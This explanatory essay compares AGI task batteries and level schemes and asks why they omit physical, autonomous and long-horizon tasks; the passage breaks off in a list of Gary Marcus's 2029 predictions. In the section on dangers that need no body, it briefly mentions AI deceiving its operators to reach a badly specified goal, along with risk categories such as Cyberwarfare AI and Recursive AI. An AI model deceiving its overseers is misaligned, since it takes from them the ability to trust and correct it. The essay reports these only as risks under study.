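# Why AGI task batteries leave out physical, embodied and long-horizon tasks

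## What AGI task batteries test and what they leave out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from software such as a chess engine, which beats every human at one task but can do nothing else. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel adopted it as a book title, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*.

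No definition of AGI has won general acceptance. Researchers disagree about which tasks count, which humans should serve as the comparison and how well a system has to do. This matters because a claim that AGI has arrived, or will arrive by some year, means little until somebody says what the system has to be able to do. Some researchers avoid the question of abilities by using the term "transformative AI", which they define by the size of its effect on society. They commonly compare that effect with the industrial revolution's.

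People who want to measure abilities have two kinds of instrument. An AGI task battery is a set of tasks whose combined results show whether, or to what extent, a system is an AGI, much as an IQ test combines vocabulary, puzzles and memory for digits. A level scheme ranks AI systems by how well and how broadly they perform. Both need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks.

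Three of the best-known efforts are Levels of AGI (2023) and a cognitive framework (2026), both from Google DeepMind, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025), whose lead author works at the Center for AI Safety. All three centre on cognitive tasks, which in this literature are tasks that need no physical action beyond giving an output. A physical task, such as cooking a meal or wiring a socket, is complete only when the system has moved, made or changed something in the material world. It requires embodiment, which means having a body with sensors to perceive and actuators to act. It usually also requires manipulation, which means grasping, moving and using objects as people do with their hands.

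### How the schemes measure generality

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems with a grid whose rows measure performance. Above Level 0, which contains no AI, the levels are "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human), "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th percentile), "Exceptional" (the 99th, called "Virtuoso" in the paper's first version) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). From "Competent" upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the skill in question, which for English writing means literate, fluent speakers of English.

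The two columns measure generality. A narrow system does one clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, counts as Superhuman but narrow. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at "Emerging AGI" because these models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did worse at most other tasks. The general column had no entries above that level.

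Levels of AGI provides a grid of levels but no task battery. A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. They guess only that the share will be very high but probably below 100%. Two people can therefore accept the grid and still disagree about where a given system belongs on it.

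Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supply what the grid lacks. For them an AGI can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew from a century of statistical work on test results, and they divide the battery into ten domains worth 10% each. Within a domain, small items carry one or a few points. A model earns the two points for arithmetic, for example, by solving more than 95% of a public set of school word problems, provided that it has not simply memorised them. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models:

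| Domain (10 points each) | A typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve algebra problems at competition level | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a visual pattern | 0 | 7 |
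| Working memory | Add an item to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number learned two days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil for one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
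| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Having a body would not have recovered any of the 43 points GPT-5 lost. It lost ten points for memory storage, seven for speed, six each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, and the rest for reasoning, hearing and general knowledge.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score of a 2025 model and cannot be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026. In October 2025, the researchers thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year, but the website has no later scores to check that forecast against. They designed the battery so that anyone can grade a system by hand, which should make updates easy, although one of the reasoning tests uses two private sets of puzzles that outsiders do not have.

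The total also depends heavily on the equal weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They say a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights give such a system too much credit, and he offers illustrative weights closer to the structure of human intelligence, with 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed. Applied to the domain scores above, however, his weights raise GPT-5 from 57% to about 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 30%, because they favour knowledge, mathematics and reading and cut memory storage from 10% to 7%. Differences of a few points in an AGI score of this kind therefore depend on a subjective choice of weights.

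The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 has a taxonomy of ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing outputs), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning, suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on these eight. Evaluators would give a system a broad set of unpublished tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The result would be a profile showing the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms on each faculty, with no total score.

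A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to do well in many real settings. They ask for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. The three systems they profile are hypothetical.

Results do not carry over from one scheme to another because the schemes use different human baselines. Morris and colleagues compare a system with people skilled at each task, Hendrycks and colleagues with a well-educated adult who has mastered every domain, and Burnell and colleagues with a cross-section of the population. For example, a system may draft contracts better than the median adult but worse than the median person who drafts contracts.

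The schemes all leave out physical tasks, autonomy and long projects. These gaps have different causes, and progress on one does not necessarily bring progress on the others, so they should not be combined into a single complaint that the batteries ignore the real world. A robot that could cook would show progress on physical tasks but not on long projects. Writing software alone for a month would require a program to work autonomously on a long project, but would involve no physical task.

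### Physical tasks

Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks in the third of six principles that they think any definition of AGI should meet. They write that physical ability "increases a system's generality, but should not be considered a necessary prerequisite". They note that physical abilities lagged behind non-physical ones in 2023 and concede that some kinds of knowledge may turn out to need a body.

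Their grid is stricter than their principle because its general column covers only non-physical tasks. A chatbot that learned to cook would become more general under the principle, but its place on the grid would not change. The top level, artificial superintelligence, requires outperforming every human across the same range of non-physical tasks, so a system could reach it without being able to pick up a cup.

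Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to test what a mind can do, and they treat the quality of its "actuators or sensors" as a separate matter. They also list the absence of kinesthetic abilities, those of bodily movement, among the paper's limitations. They do include physical tasks in their definition of Replacement AI, which is AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

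On a literal reading, Google DeepMind's framework is an exception, because it makes control of a body part of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues define generation as the ability to produce outputs "such as speech, text, motor movements, and computer control actions", and they introduce the abilities in their taxonomy as ones we should expect a generally intelligent system to have. That reading commits them to more than Levels of AGI does, although Legg, Morris and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers.

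The appendix, which contains the full taxonomy, does not support this reading. It describes motor control in one line, as the ability to control a body or robotic actuators, and lists no sub-abilities or tasks for it. Vision has thirteen sub-abilities, from detecting brightness to understanding a written text. The short entry for motor control proves little by itself, since using a computer and using tools also get one line each, and the appendix lists abilities but no finished tests for any of them.

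In discussing future tests, Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in areas such as metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, but do not mention motor control. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the announcement that accompanied the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited the public to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions, but not for generation, with $200,000 in prizes. The framework names motor control but does not yet test it, and neither document contains a plan for testing it or a rule for how a system without a body would score on it.

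Hendrycks and colleagues exclude touch, while Burnell and colleagues only postpone it. They think that touch, smell and a sense of temperature could be highly useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing, but they find the importance of these senses for intelligent behaviour unclear and do not cover them in detail in what they call an initial version.

### Autonomy

Real-world autonomy means pursuing a goal in an open environment without a person supplying the next step. Morris and colleagues give it a scale of its own, with six steps that describe how people and an AI system share the work:

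- At Autonomy Level 0 there is no AI, and the human does everything.
- At Level 1 the AI is a tool. The human controls the task and hands over dull sub-tasks, such as checking grammar.
- At Level 2 it is a consultant, with a substantial role but only when a human calls on it, as when someone asks for a summary of a set of documents.
- At Level 3 it is a collaborator, and human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals.
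- At Level 4 it is an expert that drives the work, while the human gives guidance or does sub-tasks.
- At Level 5 it is an agent that acts fully on its own.

Greater ability "unlocks" higher steps on this scale, but people don't have to use them. Morris and colleagues expected the collaborator role to become likely with Competent AGI, and the agent role only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. A hospital could own an Expert AGI and still consult it only when a doctor had a question. The choice depends on the risk, the task and what people want to keep doing themselves.

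A system can therefore qualify as an AGI even if nobody has ever let it work alone. Under another of the six principles, demonstrating that a system can do the required tasks should be enough. The definition should not require deployment in the open world, because legal and ethical obstacles would then decide whether the system counted. Capability and autonomy are not completely separate, though, because Morris and colleagues require metacognitive abilities such as knowing when to ask for help, and they doubt that the collaborator, expert and agent steps would work well without them.

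OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition includes autonomy but leaves open whether physical work is also included. Morris and colleagues grant in a footnote that it might imply robotics, since much economically valuable work is physical. They think OpenAI did not intend this, citing the closure of its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, because a company can close a division for many reasons without changing its definition of AGI.

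Neither of the two later schemes has an autonomy scale. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the ability to operate independently and indefinitely as part of a separate concept, Self-Sustaining AI, which may arrive before or after AGI. Burnell and colleagues test components of autonomy, such as setting goals and noticing one's own errors, but leave the performance of the whole system on a real workflow to tests of deployed systems.

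### Long projects

A long-horizon task is one that would take a skilled person days or weeks, with later steps depending on earlier ones, such as running an experiment or building software from scratch. None of the three schemes has a stated principle for leaving out such work, and their authors all treat it as relevant.

Morris and colleagues discuss Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to give an AI system $100,000 and see whether it can turn it into $1,000,000 over several months. They dislike the narrow focus on profit, but they praise the emphasis on complex real-world tasks and place the proposal at their Competent level. They also hope that a future AGI benchmark will include open-ended and interactive tasks, though they did not write one themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that current models use very long inputs to make up for their lack of lasting memory, and that this workaround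 fails on tasks with days or weeks of accumulated context, but their own list includes no such task. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long-horizon tasks, and add that researchers still have to demonstrate such links between faculties and real performance.

The closest thing to a reason for leaving out long projects is the rule that each task should test a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues want to find out whether a system has each underlying ability, and they worry that a strong ability can compensate for a weak one in broad tasks. Burnell and colleagues likewise ask for tasks that isolate a single faculty. A three-week project mixes planning, memory, reading and error correction, so if a system fails, it is hard to tell which ability was lacking. This explains why the tasks are short, but it gives no grounds for believing that a system that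 passes all of them could carry out such a project.

Reynolds focuses on memory. He imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems after a day's break, and asks which figure belongs in the AGI score. He proposes retesting systems after delays and in new sessions, and reporting separately whether the profile stays stable, whether learned items are retained and whether errors decline over repeated attempts. The criticism is fair for nine of the ten domains but less so for memory storage, where Hendrycks and colleagues already require recall to be tested in a new session. A system could also pass all of Reynolds's retests without ever having carried out a piece of work from start to finish.

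Evaluators who study longer tasks, chiefly the organisation METR, report results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. None of the AGI schemes include this figure in their scores.

| Scheme | Physical tasks | Autonomy | Long projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | No prerequisite, by stated principle | Separate six-step scale | No exclusion, but no task list either |
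| *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Outside the battery, by stated principle | Separate concept, Self-Sustaining AI | Absent, with no principle given |
| Cognitive framework (Burnell and colleagues) | Motor control named, with no test; touch postponed | Some ingredients tested; the rest a matter for deployment tests | Absent, with no principle given |
| OpenAI's charter definition | Unclear: "economically valuable work" may include them | Required | No mention, though much paid work runs for weeks |

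### A perfect score, worked through

*A Definition of AGI* has the most explicit task list, so readers can check how long a system would have to work, and how much physical action it would have to take, to score 100%.

The longest task with a stated length is to watch a film of up to three hours and answer basic questions about it. For *Wicked*, the system has to say who took credit for levitating Nessarose. It also has to recognize when a film does not contain the answer and spot a scene that does not fit with the rest. The whole task is worth one point. It requires sustained attention, but the system makes no early decisions that have consequences later in the task.

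The memory storage domain includes tests that span longer periods. In one, the tester teaches the system to clean a type of dataset by normalising one column, removing the outliers from another and encoding a third with a given dictionary. After "a week's worth of experiences", the tester asks the system to clean a dataset of that type. The week is only a delay, because learning and applying the procedure each take minutes and nothing the system does in between has to contribute to the result. In the film version of this test, the delay is 48 hours "(equivalent)", which suggests that the tester may compress it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero in the whole domain, so they could not handle even the delay.

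Planning, the ability that long projects most obviously require, is worth one point. A sample question asks for an itinerary for a 14-day trip through London, Bucharest and Reykjavik that fits the available flights and a meeting with a friend. The system only has to write the plan, not carry it out over two weeks.

Several tasks involve physical objects but require only an answer, so they test whether the system understands a movement without having it make the movement. In one, the system sees a picture of a suitcase with coloured lines drawn over it and says which line the zipper should follow to begin closing it. In another, it sees nine patterned blocks and works out how to turn them so that their top faces form a given design. Both tasks belong to visual reasoning, for which GPT-5 scored zero of two points.

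The task closest to movement is pointer fluency, which Hendrycks and colleagues derive from a human ability called movement time. Using a mouse, the system draws as many rough circles as it can in 30 seconds, sketches a Tyrannosaurus, and closes browser tabs one by one. To earn the point, it must be at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. The mouse can be virtual because, according to the instructions, "We do not assume the AGI must be embodied". GPT-5 failed this task, which counts for 1% of the total score.

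## The case for leaving physical tasks out

People who leave physical tasks out of an AGI test may be making either of two claims. The weaker claim is that a system can be an AGI without being able to do physical work. The stronger claim is that physical skill is not part of general intelligence, so a system should get no credit for it. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim can still want a battery to report a physical score alongside the others. The five main arguments for cognitive-only tests support the weaker claim much better than the stronger one.

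### The mind and its actuators

The main argument is that intelligence belongs to the mind, while limbs and motors only carry out its decisions. According to Morris and colleagues, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel described an AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude touch and motor skills for similar reasons. A person who loses the use of their limbs does not become less intelligent, so an AI system should not score lower because it has no limbs.

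The best-known recent version appeared in February 2026 in an invited *Nature* comment article by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. They argue that current large language models are already AGIs. To answer the common objection that these models have no body, they give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Johnson, summarising the point for the university, says that Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence, so motor abilities should not be a prerequisite for intelligence. They also try to separate what intelligence requires from what evolution happened to give humans. Nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

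The Hawking case refutes the claim that a mind needs working muscles to be intelligent. It is weaker evidence against the claim that controlling a body is itself a form of intelligence. Hawking grew up with full use of his body, and his illness attacked the nerves that drive the muscles. A language model may lack motors, the ability to control them, or both, and the comparison with Hawking covers only the lack of motors. Burnell and colleagues put motor movements in the same cognitive faculty as speech and text, so even a cognitive framework can treat control of a body as a mental ability.

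The possibility that a system needs a body to learn certain things about the world is a weaker reason to include physical tests than it may seem. If a system without a body could never understand how liquids behave, for example, it would fail written or visual questions about liquids, so a cognitive battery would detect the gap without physical tasks.

A harder problem is applying the case for exclusion consistently. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) considers the proposal to count learning, planning and reasoning as AGI and leave navigation and motor control to robotics. It replies that the same reasoning would also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract thought. Early AI research worked with such abstractions for decades, and the paper argues that this left out the difficult parts of the problem and how abilities depend on each other.

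*A Definition of AGI* is open to this objection. Its battery gives ten points to vision and ten to hearing, so a blind or deaf adult would lose most of one or the other, despite being no less intelligent than anyone else. Hawking would also have done badly on parts of it, because three points depend on a voice that sounds natural rather than robotic and on conversation without long delays, and others depend on writing speed, reaction time and moving a pointer. Anyone who excluded "actuators or sensors" on principle would have to drop or rewrite these items.

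Hendrycks and his co-authors could fairly answer that their visual tasks measure how a system interprets an image, not how good its camera is, but the same defence applies equally well to touch. Telling silk from cotton by feel, or finding a key in a full pocket, takes interpretation as well as a sensor. The psychological theory behind the battery doesn't settle which abilities belong in it either. Reynolds counts about sixteen broad abilities in that theory, while the battery has ten domains, two of which (memory storage and memory retrieval) come from splitting a single ability. Including sight and omitting touch was therefore a choice, and it still needs a reason.

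No usable definition of AGI requires a system to do everything. Chen and his co-authors point out that no individual human can do every cognitive task, so critics who want physical tasks included have to explain why movement belongs in the required range. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists this among its failed definitions, partly because it seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion and so is not really general.

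The history of the term "AGI" doesn't explain why physical tasks are left out. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition covers nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence, and much of that work is physical. Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin wrote in 2007 of solving complex problems "in a variety of contexts", without mentioning bodies. These texts can support either side, so the argument that general intelligence is a matter of the mind has to rest on cases like Hawking's. Those cases show that an AGI need not have a working body, but not that physical skill should count for nothing.

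### Replies to the *Nature* comment

Several published replies to the comment mainly dispute the step from what language models do to the conclusion that they are intelligent. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and his co-authors treat people and language models as two black boxes to judge by their outputs. He argues that we do not fully understand how human minds produce intelligent behaviour, but we do know how language models work: engineers optimise them statistically to predict the next piece of text. He thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without any need to infer understanding. His objection would also apply to a robot that could cook, since engineers would know how they had trained it, so it does not depend on whether a system has a body.

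Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also replied in *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which Marcus posted on his newsletter, they argue that Chen and his co-authors confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. They cite Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. That definition could include physical settings such as kitchens and building sites, but the three make their case with examples such as medical questions and the reliability of news sources. Gary Marcus also co-wrote, with many others, *A Definition of AGI*, which leaves out motor skills, and he can reject the claim that AGI has arrived without requiring AGI to perform physical tasks.

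In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues against functionalism, the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He argues that because engineers design language models to produce humanlike language, it is circular to treat that language as evidence that the models think. This criticism could favour physical tests, because whether a newly wired socket supplies current doesn't depend on how well the electrician talks. But a working computer program or a computer-checkable mathematical proof is just as hard to fake with fluent language, and neither requires a body.

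Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, call human intelligence "social, embodied and collective". They object to comparing AI with individuals at all, which would count against any battery with a human baseline, including one full of physical tasks. *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets*, from a robotics laboratory at Brown University, rejects Alan Turing's idea that conversation without a body is a sufficient test of intelligence. One can agree and still think physical tests unnecessary, since other cognitive tests could supply what conversation lacks.

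Chen and his co-authors ask for more than conversation, and they describe three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle one includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They believe the best language models have reached the middle tier, and that this is enough for AGI because few humans reach the highest. Hendrycks and colleagues, who also don't require a body, gave GPT-5 an AGI score of 57%. Agreeing that AGI doesn't need a body therefore doesn't settle most of the dispute about whether it has arrived.

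### What a robot's score measures

Another argument is that scores on physical tasks depend on a robot's hardware as well as its intelligence. Suppose two laboratories run the same control software, one on a cheap gripper and the other on an expensive hand with pressure sensors in its fingertips. The gripper opens 40% of a set of jars and the hand opens 90%. A test meant to measure intelligence would then give the same software two very different scores because one laboratory had spent more on its robot. Tan and Jaiswal, who want AGI to have a body, themselves observe that an AGI would have different abilities in a child-sized robot and in one the size of a truck.

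Burnell and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty with speed. How fast a system solves a problem depends partly on its thinking strategies, but also on its hardware and network connection, so they do not count speed as a cognitive faculty. They still recommend measuring it across all their tests, because a slow answer can be useless, for example in a self-driving car. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed ten points out of a hundred, and a company could raise its speed score by running the same model on faster chips. If we excluded every test whose result depends on hardware, we would have to exclude speed too.

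The argument also conflicts with what Burnell and his co-authors recommend for software. They want evaluators to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. They accept that a model will seem more intelligent with better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator. It is hard to see why software tools should count as part of the system if a robot's gripper does not.

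Evaluators can also reduce the problem by keeping the robot the same and changing only the software, or by asking people to do the same task by remotely controlling the same robot. Burnell et al. already require people and AI systems to work under the same conditions, and using the same robot would extend that rule to physical tasks. The measurement argument is therefore a good reason to report physical scores separately and name the robot used, but not to leave those scores out.

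### The slow progress of robots

Morris and colleagues noted that robots lag behind software. A single threshold that required both physical and cognitive skill would therefore stay out of reach until robots caught up, and it would hide any cognitive progress made in the meantime. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both have failed it, although their scores in *A Definition of AGI* are 30 points apart.

This is a sound objection to a single pass-or-fail line, but a weak one against adding physical skill to a battery that gives a score. If the battery had an eleventh domain for physical skill, all eleven had equal weight, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero in the new one, GPT-4 would fall from 27% to about 25% and GPT-5 from 57% to about 52%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to about 27, and readers could still see how much the newer model had improved.

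The lag is also specific to today's robots. They could catch up without any change in what intelligence is, and a definition that left out whatever AI does badly would need rewriting each time AI improved at something it excluded. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not exclude other abilities because AI is weak at them. They kept memory storage in the battery although GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on it, and called it perhaps the most significant bottleneck.

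Which abilities lag in AI depends partly on where people have put their effort. According to Hannas, Chang and colleagues in *China's Embodied AI*, many AI scientists and major companies in the United States and Europe regard language models as the most promising path to AGI, while China has a broader vision that includes a nationwide, state-supported move into embodied AI. A definition limited to cognitive tasks fits the language-model strategy well. That doesn't make the definition wrong, but it is a reason to be wary of inferring what intelligence consists of from which abilities AI has developed first.

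Robotics researchers can keep progress in robotics separate from progress in reasoning by giving their goal its own name. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "Physical AGI", which it defines as a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and bodies, and acquires new skills when its knowledge falls short, without a redesign for each task. Neither a longer list of physical tasks nor a larger model would be enough to show this kind of generality. A separate name would keep slow progress in robotics from hiding fast progress in reasoning, and would keep readers from taking a high reasoning score as a sign that a system can also do physical tasks such as cooking.

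### Dangers that need no body

Some of the most serious dangers of AI do not require a robot. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Cyberwarfare AI, which could plan and carry out complex attacks on energy grids or financial systems, and Recursive AI, which could do all AI research and development without people. If a government planned to take precautions once AGI arrived, but its definition of AGI required a robot that could cook and wire sockets, it might face both kinds of system long before its precautions took effect.

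Hendrycks et al. and Morris et al. both supply premises for this argument, though neither makes it explicitly. Morris et al. expect Expert AGI to bring economic disruption and job losses. They think extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators to reach a badly specified goal, are most likely to emerge with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. They define all these levels by non-physical tasks. Some benefits could also come early, since the personalised teaching and scientific tools that Burnell et al. hope for would not require physical abilities.

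Leaving out physical tasks may still not bring the warning early enough. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that Cyberwarfare AI could arrive before AGI, as defined by their own cognitive battery. A system with no lasting memory would lose ten points on that battery but might still be able to attack a power grid. A government that waited for a score of 100% could therefore act too late, even though the battery contains no physical tasks.

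The order in which a system acquires its abilities also matters. Morris and her co-authors warn that a system that gains strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous, and an overall AGI level would not show that combination. They lean towards including tests for dangerous abilities in an AGI benchmark, run in isolation, but worry that public tests could help malicious people improve those abilities.

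At least one danger on the list requires physical work. Hendrycks and his co-authors define Pandemic AI as AI that can "engineer and produce" new pathogens, and producing them requires a laboratory. A system without a body would need human help or automated equipment, so tests of physical ability would help show how much of the danger the system posed by itself.

The early-warning argument holds up as advice about precautions, since nobody should wait for capable robots before preparing for AI that can do harm through a computer. It is much weaker as an argument about what AGI means, because governments and companies can tie their precautions to specific dangerous abilities without mentioning AGI.

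### Potential and deployment

The last argument rests on the principle that a system can qualify as an AGI without being deployed. Morris and colleagues use labour as an example. If a system had to replace a certain share of human workers to count as an AGI, the arrival of AGI would depend on employers, laws and public opinion, whereas researchers could test whether a system was capable of replacing them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats this principle, along with Morris and colleagues' caveat that the test tasks should have social, economic, artistic or other value in the real world.

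The principle is reasonable, but it doesn't count against physical tasks, because a system can do them without being deployed. A robot can cook in a test kitchen, for example. Deployment also doesn't have to be physical, as when a language model answers a company's emails. The principle does rule out a definition that requires a system to prove itself in the open world. Tan and Jaiswal come close to asking for this when they predict that most discerning AI researchers will remain unconvinced until an AI-controlled robot has succeeded in "live, uncontrolled interactions for an extended period of time". But their prediction is about what would persuade people, and it could be correct even if a shorter test in a controlled place were enough to meet the definition.

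"Potential" also needs limits, because if untested possibilities counted, nobody could ever say that a system lacked an ability. A chatbot, for example, might turn out to be good at controlling a robot if somebody connected it to one. Morris and her co-authors therefore require a demonstration, and to demonstrate a physical skill, a system has to do something physical or at least control a realistic simulation.

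"Levels of AGI" also acknowledges that a system may do worse in use than in a test. It estimates that the image generator DALL-E 2 performed at the Expert level, but says it might be only Competent in practice because most users could not write prompts that brought out its best work. The paper recommends tests that resemble actual use. For a cooking robot, that would mean a test in an unfamiliar kitchen.

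### The same arguments applied to long projects

None of these arguments justifies leaving out long projects, and the argument from the mind favours testing them. Developing a scientific theory takes sustained thought and little physical strength, and Hawking's career consisted of such work. In Johnson's account, Chen and his co-authors say that greater autonomy adds nothing to a system's intelligence, but a system need not be autonomous to work on a long project. It could work under close supervision and still have to maintain a coherent plan for three weeks.

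When a task is done entirely on a computer, supporting software can distort the result but motors and sensors cannot, and Burnell and colleagues already recommend testing a system together with its tools. Poor performance by current systems would be no better a reason to exclude long projects than it was to exclude memory storage.

The early-warning argument favours including long-horizon tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues define Cyberwarfare AI as carrying out multi-stage attacks, Recursive AI as completing a whole cycle of research, and Self-Sustaining AI as operating indefinitely. A battery of short tasks could easily miss the ability to sustain such work. Testing for this ability doesn't require deployment, since a system can spend three weeks on an isolated computer building software that no customer ever uses.

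## The case for requiring physical tasks

People argue for including physical tasks in an AGI test in three ways. Some argue from the meaning of the term. They say that AGI used to cover physical work, and that a definition limited to cognitive tasks narrows it. Others argue that a machine that can't do what a child does at home is not general, regardless of what the term meant in 1997. A third group thinks that some kinds of thinking need a body, so a system without one lacks some mental abilities as well as physical ones. Old documents can settle much of the argument about meaning, but not whether thinking needs a body.

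### What the early definitions and tests required

Mark Gubrud's 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, examines what would happen to the military balance if a country could fully automate its arms production. Gubrud defines AGI as a system that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can be used in nearly all industrial and military operations. His examples are running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle.

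Gubrud's definition covers more than a chatbot's work, but it doesn't require a robot. He describes these systems as replacements for human brains and adds that they need no competence irrelevant to their application. A system that replaces an aeroplane's pilot, for example, has to control a machine in real time but doesn't need arms, because the aeroplane already has engines and control surfaces. The definition therefore supports including the control of physical equipment, but gives much weaker support for including manual skill.

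In a 2005 article, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, argued that human-level AI would necessarily be able to do most of the tasks people are paid for. He proposed an "employment test" to replace Alan Turing's test of conversation. His lecture slides list maids and housekeeping cleaners among the jobs, along with financial examiners and computer programmers. He later relaxed the test to require only a demonstration that machines could do the jobs, whether or not any employer had automated them. This anticipated Morris and colleagues' principle that a system need not be deployed to count as an AGI, though Nilsson still included physical jobs in his test.

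The coffee test began as a prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In a 2007 ABC News interview, *Three Minutes With Steve Wozniak*, he said that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". He thought people spend ten or twenty years learning the steps involved, such as walking through a house, opening a door properly, and turning back after going the wrong way.

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, turned this into a test with rules. A robot at the door of an ordinary home has to knock or ring, explain itself to a householder with no special knowledge of robots, find the kitchen, coffee and equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues estimated that a ten-year-old could pass in the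 vast majority of homes after a week of practice in various homes. They also thought the test would be very hard to cheat on, because nobody could program the movements for every coffee maker, cupboard and worktop in advance.

*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, ranks tests in rough order of difficulty. It places the coffee test above fooling half of a panel of judges in a 30-minute conversation, but below Ben Goertzel's robot college student test. Nilsson's employment test is ranked hardest. Goertzel's robot must enrol at a human university, take classes in the same way as its classmates, and earn a degree. Most degrees involve little physical work, but they take years, so this old test covers long projects better than any of the recent batteries.

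These sources show that people had physical tasks in mind when they imagined AGI, but not that AGI required them. MIRI comments only that if a robot could make the coffee, "perhaps we should consider it to have general intelligence". This treats success as a sign of general intelligence but leaves open what failure would mean, and Goertzel's student test does the same. Similarly, a physics degree shows that somebody can do algebra, but plenty of people without one can do it too.

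Adams and colleagues also do not clearly require physical tasks. They call the coffee test an equivalent of the Turing test for *embodied* AGI, and they describe their final goal as matching people in "the full breadth of cognitive and intellectual abilities". In another of their seven scenarios, an AI system attends a high-school class through a virtual world and does not have to interpret video, recognise speech or keep its balance. Of the early proposals, only Nilsson's clearly requires physical work, and even he asked for most paid tasks rather than all of them.

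### Marcus's two lists

Gary Marcus has put cooking on one list of AGI tasks and left it off another. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him a bet of $100,000. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things, which he had adapted from a list written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis:

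- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
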